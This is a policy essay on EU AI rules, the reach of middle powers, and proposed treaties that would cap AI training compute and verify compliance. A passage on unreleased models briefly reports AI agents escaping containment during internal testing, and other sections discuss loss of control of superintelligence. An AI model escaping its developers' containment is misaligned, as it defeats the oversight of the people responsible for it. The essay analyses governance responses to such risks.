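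Other companies have held products back for longer. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until April 2025 and blamed EU competition rules. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer its new image-processing models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and the licence for Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based there. Meta gave up some European users but did not change what it offered elsewhere. Withholding a product for a few months costs much less than leaving a market, so a company can also use delay to put pressure on regulators.

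X's response to misuse of its Grok chatbot is mixed evidence on whether governments can change a company's conduct worldwide. In January 2026, users were making sexualised pictures of real people with Grok. X stopped Grok's account, for all users, from editing photographs to show people in revealing clothing, but blocked the generation of similar images only in places where they were illegal. Britain, Indonesia, Malaysia and others were pressing the company as well as the EU, so the EU was not solely responsible for the worldwide change. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened a formal investigation later that month.

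None of these cases arose from the AI Act's rules for frontier models, which are too new to have produced much evidence. The Code is a better test of Iradukunda's argument. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would push frontier developers towards safer practices, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before it existed. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared a late draft of the Code with what leading companies already did voluntarily. Where the two match, the Code may stop a company from abandoning a practice, but it did not cause the practice.

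The most likely worldwide benefit is better information. If European rules lead a developer to test a model for a dangerous ability, the developer learns about a danger that exists in every market. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026), Christoph proposes test reports in a common format that covers which version the testers examined, what access they had and which dangers they looked for. Regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could then use the results without repeating the tests. If the Commission or the company shared the reports, a government with little influence over OpenAI would benefit even if OpenAI changed nothing else.

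### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined how far other weaker states have gone in regulating general-purpose AI. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of nineteen countries and the EU. They looked for rules about general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded where a full search found nothing and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction.

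They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law.

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Whom or what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | Model developers and others |
| Brazil | 18 | Courts, elections and crime |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Online safety and crime, with no duty on model developers |
| South Korea | 8 | AI businesses, including developers |
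| Seven others together | 21 | Mostly particular sectors or uses |

The contrast is sharpest for evaluation, where sixteen jurisdictions have 136 provisions between them but only six of those provisions are in binding law. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding duty that applies to developers. South Korea's compute threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore falls under the EU's strictest rules but not South Korea's.

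Governments have been more willing to create testing bodies than to give them power. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or similar body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, but it cannot order changes. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would impose binding duties on developers, but none has passed.

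Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the 22% does not describe weaker states in general. They also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete. Counting provisions measures how much a government has written, not how strict its rules are.

Rules without legal force can change behaviour. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's purchasing guidelines require tests before release and after a major update, but only for systems sold to the government. In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it. By the stricter definition of binding, this recommendation probably bound more companies than an unenforced law would have.

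Most governments in the study regulate the hospitals, banks or online platforms that use AI, which they already have authority over. A bank that must prove its AI system is safe may demand test results from the developer, who will supply them if the bank is a valuable enough customer. Governments with less influence can also use the EU's powers indirectly. Drawing on Iradukunda, Schwab and colleagues suggest that these governments record serious incidents and share them with the EU's AI Office, which can investigate the developer.

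### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that this approach cannot steer American AI development. He accepts that the Code's safety chapter implements the Act effectively. But he expects developers to ask the US government for help and use their own economic weight to get around any European rule that seriously burdens them. He also doubts that the Code adds enough to California's law on frontier models to justify the effort that went into it.

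Defenders of the Act can say that it only sets conditions for sale and leaves American development alone. Leicht replies that this distinction makes little practical difference, because the conditions change how a company develops its models if it needs the European market and cannot build a separate product for it. His reply assumes that companies cannot limit their compliance to Europe. If Christoph is right that they can do so for most of it, the Act intrudes less on American development than Leicht suggests, but it also achieves less in the United States.

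Leicht also thinks that regulation from abroad works best when few politicians are paying attention, because officials can build routines of compliance before opposition forms. The GDPR benefited from this, but Washington now watches closely for foreign rules that affect its companies. He adds that foreign campaigns to restrain American developers discredit AI safety in the United States and use up influence that middle powers need for their own economies. He would rather these countries prepare for AI misuse and for the loss of jobs and tax revenue.

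Schwab and colleagues answer that most of the governments they studied already do what Leicht recommends, since their rules mainly concern the use of AI. Events since August also weaken his point about repeated delays in enforcing the Act. The latest delay, in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, applies to high-risk systems, not frontier models. The Commission's powers over frontier models took effect on schedule, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered its questions at a time of intense political attention to AI.

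However, answering questions is a small burden for a developer. Leicht's prediction concerns burdensome demands, and the Commission has not yet made one. An order to withdraw a leading model or delay its release would be a proper test. If the Commission found a serious failure but settled for vague promises after American objections, that would support his prediction.

### American trade pressure

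Washington has already used trade to fight foreign rules on technology companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory.

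The EU has resisted better, fining Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and X €120 million that December despite Trump's threats. But tariffs can easily outweigh a fine. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra two-percentage-point tariff on that trade would come to more than €10 billion a year, while the maximum AI Act fine for Alphabet is roughly €9 billion. American importers would pay the tariff at first, but European exporters would lose sales. Washington could also bring up its support for Ukraine, as it did in the talks over ASML.

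Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions further. The Commission would find it easier to defend a request for better containment of models being tested, which would also protect Americans, than a large fine.

### Models that never go on sale

A developer may keep its most capable model for its own staff, perhaps to write software or design the next model. Conditions on sales have the least force in this case, because the company is not seeking market access for that model.

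The AI Act applies to companies that intend to sell a model in Europe even before the sale. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, and developers must notify the Commission once they know they are building a model with systemic risk. Article 55 also covers risks that arise during development.

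The law is less clear about a model that the company never intends to sell. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market. But the Commission's guidance treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the company needs the model to provide a service to others. If a company in California used a secret model to train a smaller one, then sold the smaller one in Europe, the Commission might argue that the secret model was essential to the product. The company could answer that it used the secret model only for research, and no court has settled the point.

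The escaped agents raise a similar problem. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the EU won't apply the rules while a company is testing a model, but will if the model escapes and affects the European market. On that view, the EU can investigate an escape but cannot supervise the model before it escapes. Bloomberg's sources suggest the rules could apply more widely, because the incidents may show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

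Even if the Commission won that argument, its remedies would be weak. It could fine the company or restrict the models that the company sells in Europe. American authorities can go further. California already requires large frontier developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, even if they never sell those models.

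## A treaty among weaker states that penalises outsiders

Market rules apply to what a developer sells, so they barely constrain a model that never leaves an American data centre. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a paper from the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a treaty among weaker states that targets development itself. Members would forbid work towards superintelligence on their own territory and penalise countries that continued it. Neither the United States nor China would have to agree at the start.

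The plan follows from a forecast in an earlier paper by the same team. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the best system will also improve fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. A middle power could then do little more than ally itself with one of the leading states and hope that the winner respected its sovereignty. If the winner lost control of its ASI, even a loyal ally would die with everyone else. The team concludes that most middle powers should want nobody to build ASI.

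### From red lines to self-defence

The treaty would start by setting red lines for AI research and development, with a penalty for crossing each one. A state could avoid the penalties by accepting inspection, under rules like those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The red lines would be public, so that outsiders knew in advance what penalty each step would bring. All members would act together, which would spread any retaliation across the group.

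From the beginning, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. The paper cites nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members sell nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under inspection, and since 2000 the Chemical Weapons Convention has banned trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

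The chemical treaty offers some evidence that such a rule can move the United States. American chemical companies estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if their country stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The United States ratified it in April 1997, days before it took effect. But the trade rule helped to finish something the government already wanted. The United States had helped to write the treaty, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985.

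If a non-member pursued more dangerous research, the penalties would rise to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. For instance, members might impose sanctions when a country started a training run above the treaty's limit, and an embargo when it let AI systems take over most of its AI research. Members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could claim a right to defend themselves by force.

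The treaty would take effect only once its signatories together had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. A government could therefore sign early without facing a superpower alone, because it would have no obligations until enough others had joined.

### Which states could bring it into force

Signatories would need a fifth of world GDP and a fifth of world population. That is about $23.7 trillion of the $118.35 trillion in the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* for 2025, and about 1.6 billion of the 7.99 billion people in its *Population, Total for World* for 2022. The table combines GDP for 2025 with national populations for 2022, mostly from the World Bank's *Population 2022*. Population shares have changed little since then.

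| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30.2% | 9.5% | No |
| EU and India | 21.3% | 23.3% | Yes |
| The six in the first row, plus Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 33.9% | 21.3% | Yes |

For rich states, the population threshold is much harder to meet than the GDP threshold. The six states in the first row have 1.5 times the GDP the treaty requires but less than half the required population. A group of populous, poorer countries would have the opposite problem. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh have 32% of the world's people and 7.5% of its GDP.

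India isn't strictly necessary, but it is very hard to replace. Without India, which has 17.7% of the world's population, the rich group needs either all four of the large countries in the last row or a longer list of smaller ones. If the group relied on those four, each could hold up the treaty and ask for something in return. With India, the EU needs nobody else, although the margin on GDP is thin. If Germany refused to sign, India and the remaining 26 EU members would have only about 17% of world GDP.

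The EU may not be able to sign as a single bloc either. It controls trade policy, but a treaty that also covered export licences and the use of force would need the consent of national governments. The likely members have shown little interest in such a treaty. India, Japan, Britain and France were not among the first to sign even the mild September appeal for control of frontier AI. Amadori, who co-wrote the proposal, points to more than 70 British politicians from several parties who want their prime minister to lead an agreement banning superintelligence, but that is much weaker support than a government's willingness to embargo the United States.

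GDP and population are also poor measures of a coalition's control over AI. The EU and India would bring Dutch lithography machines into the treaty, but no large supplier of high-bandwidth memory and no Taiwanese chip factories. Taiwan would be especially hard to include because most governments don't recognise it as a state.

### How one leading state might join against the other

The coalition is supposed to grow because each new member makes it more costly to stay outside. A country that sells mainly to the EU and India would lose more from trade restrictions than one that sells mainly to the United States, so it should join sooner. Once it joins, outsiders lose free access to its market too, which gives the next country more reason to join.

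At some point the coalition would be large enough to affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Either country could then badly hurt the other by joining, because the last holdout would face nearly the whole world. The paper predicts that if this happens early enough, the holdout will give up the race too.

China seems more likely than the United States to join first, because a state that is behind gives up less by stopping. In Aarne and Petrie's model, with the values used earlier, a follower with a 20% chance of winning has an expected payoff of 0.27 from racing and 1 from a treaty that both sides keep. If China stopped and the United States went on to win, China would get 0. China should therefore join if it believes the enlarged coalition has more than a 27% chance of stopping the United States. Reaching that threshold is not impossible, but China would have to let foreigners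 inspect its data centres while the United States kept building.

Once China joined the treaty and stopped racing, the United States would no longer have a serious competitor, and its chance of winning might rise from 80% to 95%. Racing would then be worth 1.28 to it instead of 1.08. To bring the United States into the treaty, the coalition would need a penalty that took about 22% off the value of winning, up from about 8% before China joined. China's market and rare earths would give the coalition more means of applying pressure, but the United States would also have more to gain from racing. With no rival close behind, American officials might also judge the race less dangerous, which would make them more willing to continue it.

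If Washington acted first, the coalition would have a much better chance. It would then control chip design and every other main chokepoint, provided the allied suppliers also joined, and China would have to rely on its own scarcer chips. But the country with the most to give up would have to act before the others, which a treaty among weaker states was supposed to make unnecessary.

Beliefs about the risk of catastrophe could change these results more than any penalty. With the same prize and a 95% chance of winning, a US government that put that risk above about 30% would prefer the treaty even without a penalty for staying out.

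### What the trade rules did in the Montreal Protocol

The best precedent for a treaty that grows by penalising outsiders is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, which damage the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them and buying their refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. Non-members could be exempted from these trade bans if they showed that they were obeying the limits.

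The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why the trade restrictions mattered. Every country benefits from a healthier ozone layer, even if it does nothing to protect it, so each would like to leave the work to others (the free-rider problem). Without trade restrictions, a country was always better off staying out of the treaty, but with them its best choice depended on how many others had joined.

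Invented numbers can show how trade restrictions change a country's incentive to join. Suppose that cutting CFCs costs a country 10 and that its own cuts bring it only 2 in better health. It saves 8 by staying out, however many others take part. Now suppose that it would lose 32 if all its trading partners joined and stopped trading with it in these goods, and proportionally less if only some did. Once partners with a quarter of that trade have joined, staying out loses it 8 in trade, which cancels the saving. If any more join, it does better by joining too. Each country that joins also increases the loss for its trading partners still outside, which brings them closer to the point where joining is better.

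Barrett stresses that the threat must also be believable. Members had a reason to carry it out, since open trade would have let factories move to countries without limits and undercut those that complied. The treaty's threshold for taking effect helped at the start. Eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had to ratify it first, so early members knew the treaty would cover most of the market.

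The trade rules seem to have worked on some exporters. South Korea, which exported appliances and electronics, joined in 1992. India and China also wanted money. In 1990 the members set up a fund to help poorer countries with their costs, with $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty, but because several things changed at once, nobody can say exactly how much of the growth in membership came from the trade rules.

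The United States, however, was one of the treaty's main backers. Its negotiators pushed for the trade restrictions, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to sell substitutes. Barrett cites an official American estimate that halving CFC use would bring the country benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone, at a cost of $21 billion. Because a leading state helped to design the penalties that other countries faced, the Protocol is not an example of weaker states using trade to restrain an unwilling leader.

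Two features of AI weaken the mechanism. In the invented example, a country that stayed out saved 8 but could lose up to 32 in trade. If a government believes that winning the race is worth 60, even losing all 32 won't persuade it to join, and there is no tipping point.

The AI treaty would also differ from the Montreal Protocol in where the restricted goods are made. Most of the world's largest CFC producers joined the Protocol, so members could go on trading with them. Early members of the AI treaty would cut themselves off from the two main producers, the United States and China. If the import limits covered ordinary assistants and coding tools, European and Indian companies would lose the best products while American companies kept them. A narrower ban, on services from developers that crossed a red line, would do less harm to members and would resemble the Protocol's exemption for outsiders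 that obeyed the CFC limits. But it would also put less pressure on Washington at first.

### Free riders inside and outside the coalition

A ban on ASI would protect Chile whether or not Chile joined the coalition enforcing it. Suppose success is worth 100 to Chile, its membership raises the chance of success by one percentage point, and it would lose 3 by helping to impose sanctions. Chile would lose 3 to gain 1, so it stays out. If it would lose 4 by being excluded from the coalition's trade, it joins. But if membership also means giving up American AI services worth more than 2 to Chile, it stays out.

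The entry threshold eases this problem for the largest signatories. In a coalition of the EU and India, either can prevent the treaty from taking effect by refusing to sign, so neither can stay out and rely on the other to bring it into force. The treaty can take effect without the states that join later, so the trade rules have to give them a reason to join.

MIRI, writing about a similar treaty that the United States and China would both join early, describes several other ways outsiders could weaken a coalition. Members have to monitor every country that stays out, which is a heavy expense for small states with little intelligence capacity. Companies outside the treaty can sell AI more cheaply because they spend nothing on compliance, and their competitors inside will lobby their governments to leave. A few experienced researchers who move abroad could give an outside project abilities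 it would otherwise lack.

MIRI would address these problems with rewards as well as bans. Poorer members would get technical help and a share of the coalition's computing power for approved uses, while richer members would cover most of the monitoring costs. The offer is generous if the United States and China contribute, but a coalition without them has less than a fifth of the world's AI compute to share, and much of that is in countries that might not sign.

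### Retaliation, endurance and time

Washington could make separate offers to members, as it could with a group of chip suppliers, whatever the treaty's terms on sharing costs. It might lower tariffs for India while punishing the Netherlands, and the first member to accept would probably get the best terms. Leicht puts this objection more harshly, calling the plan an all-in strategy that gives members no way to back down and rewards those who desert.

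One of the plan's authors has conceded that the first version did not deal with pressure on individual members, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Those would help only if other members were prepared to impose them on a country that the United States was protecting. The author put more weight on conviction, arguing that a bribe is unlikely to tempt a government that expects even a successful ASI project to end its country's independence. This is probably right, but few governments expect that today, so a treaty that depends on this belief needs to persuade them before it turns to sanctions.

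Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end just because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless its text says otherwise. If India left, the EU would still have to impose the sanctions it had promised, even though the coalition's share of the world's population would have fallen from 23.3% to 5.6%. The drafters would have to decide whether the duties should lapse at that point. A clause suspending them would protect the remaining members, but Washington could also see from it which country to win over.

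The plan's designers accept that a leading state might endure almost any economic loss if it thought victory was near. The United States produces 26% of the world's GDP, according to the World Bank, and exports only about 11% of what it produces. Losing sales to the coalition would hurt many American companies but would not stop the economy. MIRI offers the sanctions on North Korea as a model for treating outsiders, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite them, with an economy far smaller and poorer than that of the United States.

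The same author answers that economic measures could at least slow the leader down and give the members time to prepare stronger ones. But the main measure available to a coalition of the EU and India would be withholding new lithography machines, which made no difference in the first year of the earlier example.

Time is also short because treaties can take years to enter into force. The Montreal Protocol took sixteen months from signature, even with American support and several years of preparatory talks. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years. A treaty signed at the end of 2027 might take effect in 2029 and start to slow Washington or Beijing in 2030, while leaders there may expect ASI within two to five years. By the proposal's own account, economic pressure works best early, before AI takes over most AI research. But starting early means asking countries to accept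 the costs before most of their voters see the danger.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as more states stop aligning themselves with either the United States or China, those two will find it harder to make an agreement and bring their allies along. A coalition of weaker states might recruit unaligned countries more easily, but it would also find them harder to keep, since they would have no common protector and few shared enemies.

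### Self-defence under the UN Charter

When sanctions fail, the treaty relies on force. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution against themselves. Article 51 also preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. In 1986 the International Court of Justice described armed attacks as the gravest forms of the use of force, and held that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country did not qualify. A dangerous training run involves no force until somebody uses the model or the model escapes.

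Some governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. They usually start from a dispute between the United States and Britain over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming and leave no choice of means and no time to deliberate. The response must also be proportionate.

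A coalition that had spent two years moving through export controls, sanctions and embargoes would struggle to claim it had no time to deliberate. Its lawyers could answer that the last safe moment to act may come before any visible attack, because an ASI might make defence impossible. Israel made a similar argument after it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq meant to build nuclear weapons and that waiting until the reactor was running would endanger civilians. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The evidence would be even weaker in the AI case, because experts disagree about whether a given project could produce ASI and whether it would escape control.

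The treaty could not solve this by declaring dangerous research equivalent to an armed attack. Members can define terms for themselves, but the definition would not bind the United States, which would not have consented to it. Article 103 of the Charter also puts a state's Charter duties above its duties under any other agreement. The law might change if enough governments adopted the new reading and others accepted it over many years, but until then the clause would mainly be a statement of what members intended to do.

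The milder penalties are easier to defend legally. A state is generally free to stop trading with another, within the limits set by WTO rules and trade agreements. The coalition would have to argue that its restrictions fell under the security exceptions in those rules and agreements. Members could also switch off American companies' data centres within their own territory without using force against another state.

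### The danger of war

Even a lawful attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. A coalition of the EU and India would include two states with nuclear weapons, France and India, but neither could plausibly threaten to use them over a training run. Conventional strikes on American territory are hardly more believable. Sabotage and cyberattacks are more likely. But a cyberattack that did serious physical damage could count as an unlawful use of force and let the United States claim self-defence.

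Several likely members also depend on the United States, the country they would be threatening, for their defence. Germany, Japan and South Korea host tens of thousands of American troops. Their governments would be asking their armed forces to prepare against an ally that helps to protect them from Russia, China or North Korea.

Supporters reply that the race itself leads to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast that great powers will attack a rival's data centres and power supplies if they fear its ASI, an argument Delaney examines in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Amadori likewise expects the losing side to strike with everything it has before the winner gains a decisive lead. MIRI's *Summary* presents its draft treaty as a way to avoid such attacks. If these forecasts are right, a published list of red lines might make conflict less likely, because each government would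 know what the others would not tolerate.

Clear red lines also make it harder for members to back down. Members are supposed to escalate together and predictably, so a government that doubted the evidence would have to follow the others or break the treaty. A leading state that expected an attack might hide its work or hurry to finish it. If each member could judge for itself when the threat had become imminent, the most frightened one could draw the rest into a war.

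*The Closing Window* considers the opposite failure, that leaders would lose their nerve and nobody would believe their threats. It suggests that governments worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules. This is more plausible for the United States and China, which would be giving up frontier projects. A weaker state that bans ASI at home gives up something it was never going to build, so signing the treaty is poor evidence that it would fight to enforce it.

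Whether force could be worth using depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a member values everything it has at 100, and would lose all of it in a catastrophe and 40 in a war with the United States. An attack makes sense only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 40 percentage points. Aarne and Petrie estimate that chance at 10%, so even an attack that removed the whole danger would not be worth it. Amadori is almost certain that everyone will die without a global ban, and someone who believes that would accept the war if the attack had a good chance of working. But bombing or hacking a few data centres would probably only delay a country with hundreds of them, and the developer could keep copies of its model elsewhere.

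## Limits on training compute and who checks them

A coalition that threatened sanctions or force would first have to define what it was forbidding. MIRI's draft agreement defines it through limits on compute. Scher and colleagues wrote the agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, so nobody would have to coerce both at once. Weaker members would depend on those two states to police each other.

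### What members would have to do

The draft sets three compute thresholds.

| Compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²² FLOP | Developers must report the run and get approval, and inspectors may monitor it |
| More than 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training |

Post-training, the further training of a finished model, has its own limit because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but they can forbid large modifications.

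By the stricter definition of binding, the top limit would bind both leading states. GPT-4's training run used about 20 times the limit, and Grok 4's about 500 times. The limit would also end many projects in weaker states. Apertus, the open Swiss model, used about six times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

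A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list. This rule would apply in every member state, so a Brazilian university would need permission from Washington and Beijing for a fairly small experiment. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for medicine or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

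Each government would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would monitor each facility continuously, and the facility would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

The rules on chip production would take power from supplier states. Even a sale of chipmaking equipment between members would need the consent of both leading states. The Netherlands, which has struggled to keep control of ASML's exports, would formally give Washington and Beijing a veto over them. Washington and Beijing could also cap how many AI chips Taiwan's factories make each year.

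### What sixteen chips can do

The largest cluster that could stay unregistered has 16 H100s. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and about twice as many at 8-bit precision, which is less exact but good enough for much of training. If the owner uses 8-bit precision and the chips run constantly at an average of half their top speed, each chip performs 989 trillion operations a second, and all 16 perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, performing 10²⁴ FLOP takes 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years. At 16-bit precision and a third of top speed, it takes six years.

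The table uses the faster assumptions.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours |

One small cluster is therefore a minor danger, but ten working together could reach the banned level of training compute in 73 days. The draft would prohibit this because it counts chips that share a task as a single cluster. An inspector who found only one of the ten might see nothing wrong.

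Large hidden stocks of chips are more worrying. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If somebody kept 100,000 of these chips off the register and assembled them in one place, they could repeat GPT-4's training run in under three days.

### What the council leaves to everyone else

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. The council would appoint the Director-General, who would run the technical body, and could dismiss them. It could also amend the agreement for every member. Other states could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them.

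Other members would have a few rights. They could question another member's conduct and expect an explanation within five days. Each could send a representative to the division that decides which AI research to restrict, and all could attend a review conference every three years. Any member could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site, but it would go ahead only if both leading states agreed. If Kenya suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, for example, the United States could block the inspection.

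Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. A requested inspection goes ahead under the convention unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Members may hesitate to use even this stronger right, since none requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

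The draft gives two reasons for so small a council. The first is that no agreement can work without the United States and China, so its rules should reflect their power. The second is that the agreement can adapt faster as AI develops if fewer states have to approve a change. The second reason justifies a small group for urgent decisions, but it does not explain why the technical body must give all its information to the two leading states and not to other members, since sending a report to Kenya, for example, would not delay a vote.

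Scher and colleagues expect the council might admit states with particular leverage over AI development. They estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the limits elsewhere, another country could reach the frontier in a couple of years. The two leading states would therefore need other countries' cooperation, and the Netherlands or South Korea could ask for a seat in return. Under the consensus rule, a seat would come with a veto, but each new veto would make it harder to tighten the limits.

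As drafted, the agreement would prevent either the United States or China from raising the compute limit alone, but the two could legally raise it together, for example to 10²⁷ FLOP, once they had sent the other members an explanation. The weaker members would therefore depend on continued distrust between the two countries.

### An agency with equal votes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the same compute limits but gives weaker states much more power. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference of all members, a smaller council and a technical staff.

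| | Council of two | Agency with equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | Permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| To approve a challenge inspection | Both leading states | A majority of the council |
| To change a compute limit permanently | Both leading states | A majority of council members present and voting |
| Who receives evidence of a breach | United States and China | All members |
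| Who pays | Council members | All members |

The five permanent members would have guaranteed seats but no vetoes, so the ten elected states could outvote them. This design is closer than the council of two to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, although Scher and colleagues also cite the IAEA's Board of Governors as a model. The Board has 35 members, with seats for states advanced in nuclear technology, and no member has a veto. In 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, but only the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes, could impose UN sanctions.

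Weaker states should prefer the equal agency if the leading states would join it, but it would be much harder to persuade the United States to accept a body that could order searches in California against its wishes. Weaker states could first seek smaller changes to the council of two, so that all members receive evidence of a breach and a requested inspection goes ahead unless both leading states oppose it.

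### Who could detect a breach

The Call for Control asked for an institution that could enable verification but did not specify how verification would be done. Scher and colleagues assess how well each verification method would work for clusters of different sizes.

| Method | Smallest cluster it reliably covers | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | 16 chips | Governments of owners, chipmakers and distributors |
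| Site inspections | 100 chips | An agency, with the council's approval and the host's cooperation |
| Satellite images and power use | 10,000 chips | Mainly states with strong intelligence services |
| Whistleblowers | Any size | Any government or agency that an insider trusts |

To build a chip register, officials collect declarations from chip owners and compare them with sales records, which show how many chips each buyer received. Sales data from Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers would help, but it does not show where chips go once they are resold or smuggled, and a government that wants to hide chips can falsify its own register.

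Satellites can find large data centres because these sites need heavy power lines and give off a lot of heat. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Sixteen of these chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so satellites would not detect them. The United States and China have the best intelligence services for this work, though France, India and Japan also have reconnaissance satellites. A poorer state can buy commercial images that show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are doing.

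Inspectors have to go inside a data centre to find out whether it is training models or only running them. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so slow cables could prevent it while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power and network traffic, or repeat a declared task and compare the results. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. A shared agency could give Kenya access to expertise it could not afford alone, but under the two-member council the detailed findings would go to Washington and Beijing.

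Small clusters would come under control last. The draft requires states to register everything within 120 days, but Scher and colleagues' own schedule allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. By then, even a cluster near the bottom of that range could have finished a forbidden run.

Weaker members could therefore probably tell if a leading state failed to declare a very large data centre. They would be unlikely to discover a forbidden training run inside a declared one unless an inspector, a rival government or a whistleblower told them. The draft would require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers, which is one of the few ways a small state could help with verification without satellites or a seat on the council.

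### Chips that enforce the rules

Aarne and Petrie describe a way to make weaker states' consent matter more. Manufacturers would seal a small security processor together with each AI chip, in a casing that would disable the chip if someone tampered with it. Outsiders could use the processor to verify how the owner had used the chip. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a compute limit. The technology is still a proposal, and no existing AI chip has all these features.

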